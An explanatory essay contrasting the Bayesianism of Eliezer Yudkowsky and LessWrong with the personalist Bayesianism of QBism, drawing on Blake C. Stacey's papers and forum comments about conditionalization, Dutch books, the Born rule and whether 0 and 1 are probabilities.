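# Blake C. Stacey on LessWrong's Bayesianism and the Bayesianism of QBism

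## Two different things called Bayesian

Bayesians read a probability as a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone expects something to be true. Frequentists, their traditional opponents, read it as how often an outcome occurs in a long run of trials. Bayesians also disagree among themselves, and the statistician I. J. Good joked that there were 46,656 varieties of Bayesianism. One variety grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and the forum LessWrong. The LessWrong rationalists learned from his essays to treat Bayes' theorem as the law of correct reasoning. Another variety underlies QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics. Blake C. Stacey, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, works on QBism and makes fun of LessWrong's Bayesianism.

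### Stacey's papers and his comments

Stacey writes for physicists and philosophers of physics and posts his papers on the preprint server arXiv. In *QBism and the Ithaca Desiderata* (2018), he says he is one of the authors who value QBism mainly for the technical research it prompts. He also knows its history from editing a 2,349-page collection of letters by Christopher Fuchs, one of its two main founders. Two of his papers deal at length with the different schools of Bayesianism. *FAQBism* (DeBrota and Stacey, 2018) answers common questions about QBism, and *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism* (Stacey, 2019) covers the positions that its founders held and then gave up. In 2019 he also wrote about Adam Becker's book *What Is Real?* on his blog, Science After Sunclipse.

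The criticism of Yudkowsky appears on SneerClub, a forum on awful.systems for mocking LessWrong and related communities, where the rules discourage debate. A user called blakestacey accuses Yudkowsky of having given "very little thought to what Bayesian probability actually means", mainly because Yudkowsky denies that 0 and 1 are probabilities. In an exchange with another user, V0ldek, about a bad Wikipedia article, blakestacey complains that rationalists are "loud and persistent" on subjects that need expertise. blakestacey calls himself an academic and cites Jaynes by chapter. He is very likely the physicist, but this is an inference from the name and the subject matter.

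Stacey does not appear to have compared the two kinds of Bayesianism in any single essay. In the papers, he argues with other physicists, so a reader who applies those arguments to LessWrong is going beyond what he wrote there. He also warns that QBism is "largely orthogonal" to Bayesian inference as statisticians and data scientists understand it.

### Bayes' theorem

Both camps use Bayes' theorem. Suppose that 1% of the people screened for a disease have it. The test comes out positive for 80% of those who have the disease and 9.6% of those who do not. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have the disease?

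Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 80 of them test positive. About 950 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. So of the roughly 1,030 people who test positive, only 80, or 7.8%, are sick. The percentage is low because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that even a modest error rate among the healthy produces far more positives than the disease does.

Bayes' theorem is the general form of this calculation:

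P(H|E) = P(E|H) P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis (she has the disease) and E is the evidence (the positive test). P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before taking the evidence into account, and P(H|E) is the probability of H given E. With the figures above, P(H|E) = 0.8 × 0.01 / 0.10304 ≈ 0.078. The 0.10304 is the overall probability of a positive test, 0.008 from the sick plus 0.09504 from the healthy.

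Everyone in this dispute accepts Bayes' theorem, which follows in a line or two from the definition of conditional probability. All the probabilities in it are ones that a person holds at a single time. Conditionalization is a separate rule, under which a person who learns E takes her old P(H|E) as her new probability of H. The theorem alone does not connect what she believes before a test with what she believes afterwards, even though the step feels automatic in the screening example.

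### Yudkowsky and Jaynes

Yudkowsky first presented the theorem in a tutorial, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, which ZeroDivide (2014) reposted in *Bayes' Theorem*. The tutorial opens with a reader whose friends are excited about Bayesian reasoning, and who looks it up and finds only a single equation. In the more ambitious sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky builds "theses about human rationality and philosophy of science" on the same foundation. He admits that not all Bayesian researchers agree with him, "at least, not yet".

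Yudkowsky states the claim most sharply in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*. The ordinary rules of science, he writes, require scientists to accept a definite experimental result but let them back whichever hypothesis they like until one arrives. But under Bayesianism, as he describes it, there is "an exactly right probability estimate, one with no flex or room for whims" both before and after the experiment.

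This claim sets a standard that applies even to people who don't do the calculations. On this view, a physicist who reasons well without writing down a prior succeeds because her conclusions come close to those Bayes' theorem would give. In *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a frequentist critic holds Yudkowsky to the claim's full scope, "all epistemic problems in full generality", and infers that trouble in even a simple mathematical toy problem counts against it. A toy counterexample need not bother the many statisticians who use Bayesian methods merely because they often work well.

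Much of Yudkowsky's view comes from E. T. Jaynes, an American physicist whose unfinished textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* came out in 2003, after his death. Jaynes treated probability as an extension of logic. He built on the work of another physicist, R. T. Cox, who asked what rules a numerical measure of plausibility must obey for reasoning to be consistent. For instance, two correct ways of calculating the same plausibility should give the same number. Cox derived the usual rules of probability from a few such requirements, without mentioning betting.

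Jaynes added that a person's information determines the probabilities they should assign. Someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of 1/6, and giving one face 1/4 would be a mistake, like an error in deduction. This is objective Bayesianism, and for both Jaynes and Yudkowsky the objective part is the step from information to probability. Jaynes did not think the die itself contains a probability of 1/6, and Yudkowsky likewise says that no probability exists outside a mind.

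### Ramsey and de Finetti

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based their accounts of probability on gambling. Saying that my probability for rain is 0.3 means that I regard 30 cents as a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The prices I set for different tickets must then be consistent with one another.

Suppose I price rain at 0.3 and snow at 0.2, am sure that at most one will happen, and price "rain or snow" at 0.4. A bookmaker sells me the first two tickets for 50 cents and buys the third from me for 40. If it rains or snows, I collect a dollar on one ticket and pay out a dollar on another. If it stays dry, no ticket pays anything. Either way, I lose 10 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and a person whose prices rule out Dutch books is called coherent. *Cooking the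 Dutch Books* credits Ramsey and de Finetti with the theorem that prices which break the rules of probability expose the bettor to a sure loss. Conversely, a bettor whose prices obey the rules is safe from such losses.

A personalist Bayesian holds that probability theory requires only coherence. If I put rain at 5% and my neighbour, who has read the same forecast, puts it at 60%, we may both be coherent. A personalist can still think my neighbour foolish, and the weather may cost him money, but she cannot say that he broke a rule of probability. Jaynes would say that at least one of us misused the forecast.

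The objective Bayesian needs a method for turning information into probabilities, and outside simple cases like the die it is hard to find one that people agree on. The personalist needs no such method, but she has to tolerate people whose beliefs are coherent but absurd. Yudkowsky's hope of an exactly right estimate depends on the objective position, because coherence alone gives no reason to expect that a single right estimate exists.

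DeBrota and Stacey defend the personal reading of probability in the case where it looks least natural, a fair coin, whose evenly spread mass seems to fix the probability of heads at one half. They point out that calling a coin fair means assigning heads and tails equal probability, and that anyone who does so after checking the mass is relying on long experience of how such objects fall. A machine can also flip a perfectly even coin so that it lands heads every time. These are good arguments against treating chance as a property of the coin, but they don't count against Jaynes, because he rejected that view too.

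### QBism

QBism applies the personalist reading to quantum mechanics. In the textbook theory, a physicist describes an atom or a photon by a quantum state and uses the Born rule to calculate from it the probability of each possible measurement result. Physicists have argued for a century over whether the state describes the object itself. QBists think it records what one agent, the person using the theory, expects to experience if she acts on the object in various ways. For them, a measurement is such an action, and its result is an experience of hers. This is less strange than it sounds, because the state of a qubit, the simplest quantum system, is mathematically equivalent to three probabilities, one for each of three two-outcome measurements. Any view of what those probabilities are is therefore also a view of what the state is. DeBrota and Stacey reject the charge of solipsism, since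 an agent with no world outside her would have nothing to measure. They also explain that "QBism" used to be short for Quantum Bayesianism but no longer is, because there are "too many different kinds" of Bayesian, and many disagreed with the kind the QBists needed. The QBists also wanted some distance from "dogmatists," whom DeBrota and Stacey do not name, who treat every change of belief as an application of the Bayes rule.

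The Born rule is the objective element in QBism. *Notwithstanding Bohr, the Reasons for QBism* (Fuchs, 2017) treats it as a norm for an agent's decisions, and it works like an extra condition of coherence. Suppose Alice considers a reference measurement on a qubit with four possible outcomes, H₁ to H₄, and gives them the probabilities p(Hᵢ). She also has a probability r(E|Hᵢ) of getting the result E in a second measurement if she has made the first and obtained Hᵢ. She now wants her probability q(E) of getting E if she skips the first measurement. If that measurement would only have revealed a property the qubit already had, she could add up the products p(Hᵢ) r(E|Hᵢ). For a suitably symmetric reference measurement, the Born rule gives a different sum, q(E) = Σ [3p(Hᵢ) − ½] r(E|Hᵢ). If the four values of p are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and those of r are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, the classical sum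 is 2/3 and the quantum sum is 1. Betting considerations alone would never have led anyone to the quantum figure, and QBists regard the rule as a lesson that physicists have learned about the world. But the rule only relates Alice's probabilities to one another. If they clash, Stacey notes, quantum theory has no procedure for deciding which of them she should change.

### How Fuchs left Jaynes behind

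Fuchs and his collaborator Rüdiger Schack were not fully personalists at first. DeBrota and Stacey date the pair's disenchantment with Cox to 1993 and 1994. Cox's approach encourages people to think of probability as the plausibility of something that is already "out there" but unknown. That fits the screening test, where the woman is sick or healthy before anyone tests her. In quantum physics, it suggests that a measurement reveals a value the particle already had, a hidden variable, and QBists hold that there are no such values. Treating probabilities as bets avoids this suggestion, because one can bet on something that has yet to happen. This is a good reason for a quantum physicist to prefer de Finetti, but a much weaker one for a doctor or anyone else whose question has an answer before she asks it.

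The break took longer than those dates suggest. In July 1996 Fuchs was still writing to a colleague about Cox's derivation and Jaynes's book. That September he told the physicist David Mermin that in quantum physics "maximal information is not complete". The same language appears throughout "Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities", a 2002 paper by Carlton Caves, Fuchs and Schack. Other authors often cite this paper as the definition of QBism, and Stacey spends much of his essay explaining why they should not.

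His main complaint is about the word "information". Caves, Fuchs and Schack had argued that a scientist with maximal information about a system must assign it one particular quantum state or be vulnerable to a Dutch book. But then a scientist who has that information and assigns a different state is factually wrong, which makes the state look like a feature of the system after all. Calling the information "not complete" made matters worse, because it suggests there are further facts the scientist lacks, namely hidden variables. Maximal information can also be incomplete outside quantum physics. Stacey cites a toy model by the physicist Robert Spekkens in which every "atom" is always in one of four definite states. Specifying the state takes two bits, but an observer can never know more than one of them.

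The 2002 paper also borrowed an argument about priors from Jaynes. Physicists often start by assuming that repeated trials are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), so that each has the same probabilities regardless of the other results. Caves, Fuchs and Schack objected that in classical physics one can be sure the trials are identical only by knowing everything about them, and then one could predict every result. Stacey gives a QBist's reply: if the probabilities really are mine, "who's to stop me from choosing an i.i.d. prior?" The QBist may still drop that assumption once results come in. Stacey calls the 2002 argument a relic of objective Bayesianism, and describes the later change as a move from epistemic probabilities, which concern knowledge, to doxastic ones, which concern belief. The distinction matters because one can only know what is true, whereas one can hold a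 belief without any fact making it the correct one to hold.

Fuchs also changed his mind about the role of agreement between agents. Around 2000 he thought that the heart of Bayesianism was how different agents come to agree, and he insisted that any account of quantum theory include at least two of them. QBists now start from consistency within one agent's beliefs and treat agreement with others as secondary. They have not rejected Jaynes entirely. DeBrota and Stacey quote with approval his remark that Heisenberg and Bohr had scrambled facts about nature and human information into an omelette. In 2007 Caves, Fuchs and Schack wrote that they had been "confused about the status of certainty" five years before, and Caves did not follow the other two beyond that point. Fuchs and Schack first used the word QBism in a paper in June 2009. Stacey thinks "basically nothing" posted on arXiv before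 that year should count as an example of it.

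## What the Bayes rule can and cannot require

Stacey (2022) wrote *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism* to correct a common assumption in writing about QBism, that a QBist must update by conditionalization. One of his examples is a draft by the philosopher Steven French, which said that a QBist agent's beliefs "are to be updated according to Bayes' Theorem". French agreed to correct it after the two corresponded. The mistake is easy to make because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians treat conditionalization as a core rule. Stacey's note is written for philosophers and physicists and does not mention Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky thinks there is an exactly right probability both before and after an experiment, so he needs a rule for getting from one to the other, and conditionalization is the usual one.

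### Alice's probabilities on Sunday and Monday

Stacey imagines that on Sunday Alice is thinking about two events, E, which might happen on Monday, and F, which might happen on Tuesday. She settles on betting prices P₀(E), P₀(F) and P₀(F|E), where the subscript 0 marks the day on which she holds these beliefs. He gives no figures, so suppose that she gives E a probability of 0.5, and F a probability of 0.8 if E happens and 0.2 if it does not. Her probability for F must then be

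P₀(F) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

This is the law of total probability. If Alice gave F any other value on Sunday, a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against her that same day.

On Monday E happens, and Alice chooses a new probability for F, P₁(F). If she conditionalizes, she moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Stacey thinks this choice is natural and often justified, but he denies that she has to make it. E may have come with other events "so calamitous" that she rethinks her view of the world much more broadly. Ramsey raised the same possibility in 1926.

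To explain why the 0.8 doesn't bind Alice, Stacey relies on an earlier paper by two of QBism's founders, Fuchs and Schack's *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011). The paper treats a conditional probability as the price of a refundable ticket. On Sunday, Alice will pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if E and F both happen and refunds her 80 cents if E does not happen. This price has to fit her other Sunday prices, so she must value a plain ticket on "E and F" at 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 cents. But it does not commit her to any price for a ticket on F on Monday. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the ordinary Dutch book argument concerns the prices a person accepts at one time, so it cannot tie her later prices to her earlier ones.

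The day someone holds a belief about an event can differ from the day the event happens. In *QBians Do Not Exist* (2020), Fuchs and Stacey accused the philosopher John Earman of a mistake related to confusing the two. In their example, Alice, a weather forecaster, writes down on Monday her probability of rain for each day of the coming week. The figures may differ from day to day, but she has not changed her mind. She updates only if she revises the forecast on Tuesday.

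### A Dutch book over two days

The best reply to Stacey is that a bookmaker can also bet with Alice on both days. The philosopher David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. Suppose Alice announces on Sunday that if E happens she will move to 0.6 instead of 0.8. The bookmaker sells her the refundable ticket for 80 cents. He also sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if E happens, a fair price because she gives E a probability of 0.5. If E happens, he buys the first ticket back on Monday for 60 cents, which she now considers fair.

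| | E happens | E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket, bought for $0.80 | Sold for $0.60: −$0.20 | Refunded: $0 |
| Ticket on E, bought for $0.10 | Pays $0.20: +$0.10 | Pays nothing: −$0.10 |
| Alice's total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Alice loses 10 cents whether or not F happens. If she had announced a figure above 0.8, the bookmaker would have reversed the bets, so only 0.8 protects her. A personalist has to take this argument seriously, because it uses only prices that Alice herself accepts and doesn't assume that any of her probabilities are objectively correct.

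But the bookmaker has a guaranteed profit only if Alice commits herself in advance to breaking the rule in a particular way and announces it. Suppose she says nothing on Sunday, and he guesses that she will move to 0.6 and sells her the same two tickets. E happens, and she moves to 0.9. She can now sell the refundable ticket for 90 cents, a gain of 10 cents, and she makes another 10 cents on the other ticket. The bookmaker could not have known on Sunday whether to buy or sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this objection to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

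Fuchs and Schack write the missing assumption as an equation, which in Alice's case is P₀(P₁(F) = q | E) = 1. It means that on Sunday she is certain that if E happens, her new probability for F will be q. Given this assumption, coherence requires q to equal P₀(F|E), or 0.8. Without the assumption, she can move to 0.6 on Monday and still be coherent, as long as 0.6 fits her other Monday probabilities.

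The argument therefore supports a rule about plans. If Alice has a fixed plan for responding to E, it should be a plan to conditionalize. According to *Bayesian Epistemology*, the other main arguments for conditionalization, which appeal to accuracy instead of money, also support only this rule about plans. But *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, notes that some philosophers claim to have accuracy arguments for the full rule.

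A rule about plans may seem too weak. If Alice plans on Sunday to move to a probability of 0.8 and then moves to 0.6 on a whim, she seems to have done something wrong. A personalist can agree, but has to explain the mistake as something other than incoherence.

Even someone who plans how to update can face a sure loss if her evidence is of the wrong kind. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. Alice knows she will learn either "A or B" or "B or C". If she conditionalizes, her probability for B will rise to 1/2 either way. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for 33 cents that pays $1 if the prize is behind B, and sell it back to her tomorrow for 50 cents. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that people who conditionalize can lose money this way whenever the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Alice can protect herself by conditionalizing on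 the fact that she was told "A or B", which carries more information than "A or B" alone, but then she must have probabilities for what she might be told.

### Four thousand photons

Fuchs and Schack also give an example in which following the rule looks foolish. A physicist has forgotten how he set a filter inside a device that emits photons. To find out, he measures the polarization of 4,000 photons and records each result as a 0 or a 1. His prior treats the order of the results as irrelevant. About half come out as 0, so if he conditionalizes, he will bet at nearly even odds on the next one. Then he notices that his 4,000 digits are the first 4,000 binary digits of π. He suspects that a lab partner is playing a joke, and he wants to bet at 99% that the next result will match the next digit of π. Fuchs and Schack argue that he can do so without being incoherent.

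A defender of conditionalization can answer that the physicist wrote down the wrong prior. He surely gave some tiny probability to a prank involving π, even if only one in a trillion. His original assumptions gave this exact sequence a probability of roughly one in 10^1200, while the prank would produce it every time. If his prior had included the prank, conditionalization would have made him nearly certain of it, and he would not have needed to break the rule.

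This answer works for anyone whose prior covers every possibility. The physicist's did not, and he could hardly have listed every prank in advance. He has to decide what to do with the prior he had, and conditionalizing it leads to a bad bet. QBists doubt that anyone can have a complete prior. The physicist Markus Müller has argued that everything a person knows and remembers should together determine her probabilities. Fuchs and Stacey (2025), in *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, reply that no agent ever has such a total set of beliefs to work from, because her beliefs can never be made "complete and exhaustive".

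### Beliefs about future beliefs

Coherence does still place some limits on beliefs over time. An investor who buys shares at $20 and sells them the next day at $18, because he has changed his mind about the company, is sensibly cutting his losses. But if he is already certain today that tomorrow he will think $18 a fair price, he is foolish to pay $20. Van Fraassen's reflection principle generalizes this:

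P₀(F | P₁(F) = q) = q

The reflection principle requires that Alice's Sunday probability for F, given that her Monday probability for F will be q, also be q. Her Sunday probability should therefore equal the average of her possible Monday probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A plan to move to 0.6 if E happens and to 0.2 otherwise violates this, since the average is 0.4 and her Sunday probability is 0.5. A plan to move to 0.6 if E happens and to 0.4 otherwise has the right average but still violates the reflection principle, because she would reach 0.6 exactly when E happens, and her Sunday probability for F given E is 0.8.

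The principle concerns only what Alice believes on Sunday about her own future beliefs. It does not specify how she should respond to a surprise on Monday. QBists still use it, and much of the argument in *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper* (2023) relies on the averaging rule.

Many philosophers reject the reflection principle, including some who accept the Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Fuchs and Schack discuss a man who knows he will get drunk tonight and will then put his chance of an accident on the drive home at one in a million. While sober, he puts it at one in a hundred. They say he need not adopt the drunken figure now, because violating the principle only reveals a conflict, without determining how to resolve it. He can stay sober, or give his car keys to a friend. This is sensible advice, but on their account the man who gives up his keys is still incoherent,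 and it is hard to see what is wrong with his beliefs, since he is right to distrust his drunken judgment. Fuchs and Schack argue more convincingly against compulsory conditionalization than for the reflection principle, which they keep.

### The Born rule and the law of total probability

Stacey also corrects physicists who call the Born rule a quantum version of the Bayes rule. He compares it instead to the law of total probability, the sum that gave Alice her 0.5 on Sunday. She holds all the probabilities in that sum on Sunday, before she has learned anything. The same is true of QBists' preferred form of the Born rule.

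The last section gave this form for a qubit. For a quantum system of dimension d (2 for a qubit), the reference measurement has d² possible results Hᵢ. If Alice skips it, her probability for a result D of another measurement should be

Q(D) = Σ [(d+1)P(Hᵢ) − 1/d] P(D|Hᵢ)

Fuchs and Stacey write Q to distinguish this probability from P(D), the ordinary sum of the products P(Hᵢ) P(D|Hᵢ), which applies if she does make the reference measurement. The formula for Q takes this simple form only if a sufficiently symmetric reference measurement exists. Researchers have found one in every dimension from 2 to 196 and in some higher ones, and most expect one to exist in every dimension.

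In the earlier qubit example, the ordinary law gave D a probability of 2/3 and the Born rule gave it 1. The Born rule replaces Alice's probability of 1/2 for the first reference result with a weight of 3 × 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, and each of her other three probabilities of 1/6 with 3 × 1/6 − 1/2 = 0. Only the first result then contributes to the probability of D, and after that result she would be certain of D.

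The new weights can also be negative. Suppose Alice's probabilities for the reference results are instead 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, while her probabilities for D after each result stay at 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The weights are then −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The ordinary law gives D a probability of 1/3, and the Born rule gives 0. Negative numbers cannot be probabilities, so the Born rule is not simply averaging over results that Alice hasn't looked at.

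The two sums can differ because they describe two different experiments. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. It shows heads or tails whether or not Alice lifts the cup, so she can average over the two possibilities without looking. QBists deny that a skipped quantum measurement has a result. Stacey, borrowing a word from the physicist Asher Peres, calls the reference measurement "unperformed", not just ignored. The arithmetic alone does not prove him right, because the qubit might have a hidden value that the reference measurement disturbs. QBists rely on other results, such as Bell's theorem, to argue that a measurement creates something new.

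No Dutch book forces Alice to accept the Born rule, because she cannot perform both experiments at once on the same qubit. Fuchs and Stacey explain in *QBians Do Not Exist* that QBists never make Dutch book arguments across mutually exclusive experiments.

Conditionalization plays only a small role in this work. QBists once used it to support the fifth of seven assumptions from which they hoped to derive quantum theory, but they have since found a way to prove that assumption as a theorem. Stacey says that the "collapse" of a quantum state after a measurement is not an instance of the Bayes rule, though he compares it to conditionalization because in both cases an agent changes her expectations after a new experience.

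### Dissent on LessWrong

Some people on LessWrong also reject compulsory conditionalization. In August 2020 the user abramdemski posted *Radical Probabilism*, an essay named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's position. Jeffrey called the opposing view "dogmatic probabilism", much as DeBrota and Stacey speak of "dogmatists". The essay makes the same objection to the Dutch book over time as Fuchs and Schack do. The bookmaker has to know how the agent will update, so the argument applies only to agents who know how they will update.

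Jeffrey had already loosened the rule in another way. Conditionalizing on E means becoming certain of E, but people often learn from a glimpse or a rumour that leaves them uncertain. Suppose Alice hears on a crackling radio that E has happened, and her probability for E rises only to 0.9. Jeffrey's rule keeps her conditional probabilities for F, which are 0.8 given E and 0.2 given not-E, so her new probability for F is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Many people on LessWrong already thought that nobody should be certain of anything, and abramdemski found it embarrassing that none of them had gone on to question conditionalization.

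The essay's main motivation is that thinking takes time. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He rightly became more confident in the theory, though he had made no new observation. Conditionalization does not easily account for this case because he already had the evidence. According to abramdemski, such changes are normal for anyone who cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs at once.

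The essay still requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have later, as do Fuchs and Schack. It also requires beliefs to settle down eventually, which conditionalization does not guarantee. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, but it is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of 3/4 and each tail cuts them to a third, so their confidence swings back and forth forever. They could avoid this by including a fair coin in the prior, but abramdemski replies that nobody can include every possibility.

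The essay's imaginary opponent, who wants to design an artificial intelligence, makes the good objection that a program needs some formula for updating, any formula is predictable, and a predictable update has to follow the Bayes rule or Jeffrey's extension of it. Stacey replies that even a program often can't predict the result of a computation before finishing it. The case for conditionalization is still strong for an ideal reasoner who has a complete prior, knows how it will update and has unlimited time to think. Yudkowsky's standard of correct reasoning describes such a reasoner, but neither Alice nor any scientist is in that position.

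Even Yudkowsky makes exceptions in practice. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he imagines giving a hypothesis odds of a quadrillion to one against and then seeing evidence that favours it by a billion to one. Conditionalization would leave the odds at a million to one against. Yudkowsky says he would instead decide that he "was wrong about that quadrillion to one thing", and he calls this a non-Bayesian update. The physicist with the 4,000 photons does much the same. But Yudkowsky thinks a reasoner with well-calibrated priors would almost never need to do this, so for him it corrects a mistake in the original number. On the QBist view, the physicist can change his mind without having made a mistake, because coherence is the only standard a prior must meet and his first prior met it.

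## Whether anything can have probability 0 or 1

Someone who always conditionalizes can never correct a mistaken certainty. If P(H) = 1, then P(H|E) is also 1 for any evidence E with a probability above 0. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by arguing that nobody should assign a probability of 1, and that 1 is not even a probability. He made this case in two essays of January 2008, *Infinite Certainty* and *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. A SneerClub thread about them, a mocking exchange with more insults than arguments, contains blakestacey's most detailed criticism of Yudkowsky. The thread probably dates from late 2023 or early 2024, since a January 2025 copy on feddit.it, a linked forum that mirrors posts from awful.systems, labels the comments a year old.

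### Ten thousand statements

Yudkowsky thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but he does not claim to be absolutely sure of it, because he could have hallucinated or misremembered his evidence. He argues in *Infinite Certainty* that claiming 99.99% confidence means claiming that you could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and get about one wrong. For 99.9999%, it would be a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. He allows that someone might reach 99.99% for 2 + 2 = 4, but he doubts it for "53 is a prime number".

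He cites an anecdote by Peter de Blanc (2008), in a post also called *Infinite Certainty*, about a 2006 online chat with someone who was sure that 7 is prime and agreed to pay $100 if it was not. They made the same agreement for larger and larger numbers until they accepted 51, which is 3 × 17. People do get careless in this way, but anyone can check that 53 is prime by trying to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The loser was wrong to treat the claim that 51 is prime as being as certain as the claim that 7 is.

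According to blakestacey, 10,000 such statements are easy to make. Every day he can say that the man in front of him at the shop won't win the Powerball lottery. One ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot, so the chance that any of 10,000 such statements is wrong is about 1 in 29,000. He also gives a line of code that draws 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and checks whether each is at least 0.9999. He says the answer will be no in all but one case, which is true only on average. About 37% of runs give exactly one yes, and about the same share give none.

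These examples show that 99.99% confidence is not unusual when a known mechanism sets the odds. But Yudkowsky asked for a new kind of statement each time because he worried about mistakes in the speaker's own reasoning. The lottery is also not a case of certainty, since a chance of 1 in 292 million is still more than 0.

A personalist can accept part of Yudkowsky's test. If Alice gives each of 10,000 statements a probability of 0.9999, coherence requires her to expect one error on average. But counting her errors would not settle whether 0.9999 was right. Even if it was right and the errors were independent, she would make three or more about 8% of the time. DeBrota and Stacey make a similar point against frequentists in an imaginary dialogue, where an event with probability 0.75 need not happen exactly 750 times in 1,000 trials.

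### Log odds

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky turns from human error to mathematics. He converts a probability P into odds, P/(1 − P), which make Bayes' theorem simpler to use. You multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell rings 20% of the time if the die shows a 1 and 10% of the time otherwise. The odds on a 1 start at 1:5. If the bell rings, they double to 2:5, a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

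Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence moves the log odds by a fixed distance. Yudkowsky follows Jaynes in measuring this distance in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds (natural) | Log odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9.2 | 40 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 11.5 | 50 |
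| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

On the usual scale, 0.9999, 0.99999 and 1 look almost equal. In log odds, the first two are 10 decibels apart and 1 is infinitely far from both, so no finite amount of evidence can raise anyone's probability to 1. Yudkowsky proposes excluding 0 and 1 from the probabilities, just as mathematicians exclude infinity from the integers.

In reply, blakestacey imagines a man who loves his clock so much that he measures every speed by the time it takes to cover a standard distance. An object at rest never covers it, so the man announces that zero is not a speed. This is a good objection, because a quantity can exist even if one scale has no finite number for it. Yudkowsky's scales also differ in which probabilities become infinite. Ordinary odds turn 1 into infinity but keep 0 at 0, and odds against an event do the reverse. Yudkowsky himself points out that 0 stays at 0 in ordinary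 odds, though blakestacey reports him as saying that converting either 0 or 1 means dividing by 0.

Still, one part of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on the scale. Evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from below 1 to exactly 1 only if that evidence would have had no chance of appearing if the hypothesis were false. Relativity is a better comparison for his argument than the clock. Physicists sometimes replace speed with a quantity called rapidity. Gains in rapidity add up each time a rocket fires its engine, but light's rapidity is infinite, which helps explain why no rocket reaches the speed of light. The speed of light is still a speed, though, and 1 can likewise be a probability that ordinary evidence never reaches.

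### E or not E

blakestacey argues that the probability that E either happens or doesn't has to be 1. If Alice prices a ticket that pays a dollar "if it rains or does not rain" at 99 cents, a bookmaker can buy it from her and make a cent whatever the weather. Yudkowsky's own formula for odds relies on this. The odds on E are P(E) divided by P(not-E), and he writes P(not-E) as 1 − P(E), which assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1.

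Yudkowsky partly concedes the point, admitting that probability theorists would have to rederive any theorem that relies on probabilities summing to 1. But he adds that a real die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge or a meteor might hit it. This shows only that the list of results is incomplete, and "1 to 6, or anything else" would complete it. He recognizes this, and says that one could introduce a symbol for all the possibilities he has not considered, and then a symbol "T" for infinite certainty. He would rather do without such symbols, and compares himself to mathematicians who reject infinite sets. But he does not supply the new derivations, so his theory remains a proposal.

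The thread also discusses P(A|A), which equals 1 by definition. blakestacey quotes Yudkowsky's answer that this is a ratio of two probabilities and not an "actual probability", and replies only with an insult. He could have replied that anyone who conditionalizes on E takes P(E|E), which is 1, as the new probability of E. Yudkowsky, for example, gets his 2/7 by treating it as certain that the bell rang. Yudkowsky could use Jeffrey's rule instead, so that someone who was 99% sure of hearing the bell would give the 1 a probability of 28.4% instead of 28.6%. But he would then have to stop treating conditionalization as the general rule for learning.

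Two further replies concern Yudkowsky's consistency. blakestacey says that Jaynes uses 1 as a probability in the second chapter of his textbook. This would matter if Yudkowsky had claimed Jaynes's authority for the ban, but he cites Jaynes here only for log odds. blakestacey also says that Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics contain amplitudes with an absolute value of 1. The squared absolute value of an amplitude gives a probability, so these would give a probability of 1. The amplitude reply is his weakest. An author can stipulate a perfect device in an exercise without believing that one exists. Yudkowsky also favours the many-worlds interpretation and takes amplitudes to be part of the world rather than degrees of belief, which is how a QBist sees them.

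### Cromwell's rule

The ban on probabilities of 0 and 1 fails as mathematics, but it is much better as advice about empirical claims, such as that nothing travels faster than light. The statistician Dennis Lindley called similar advice Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley recommended giving a small probability even to the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise astronauts who came back with the cheese could not change your mind. His rule exempts logical truths, so it allows "E or not E" to have a probability of 1.

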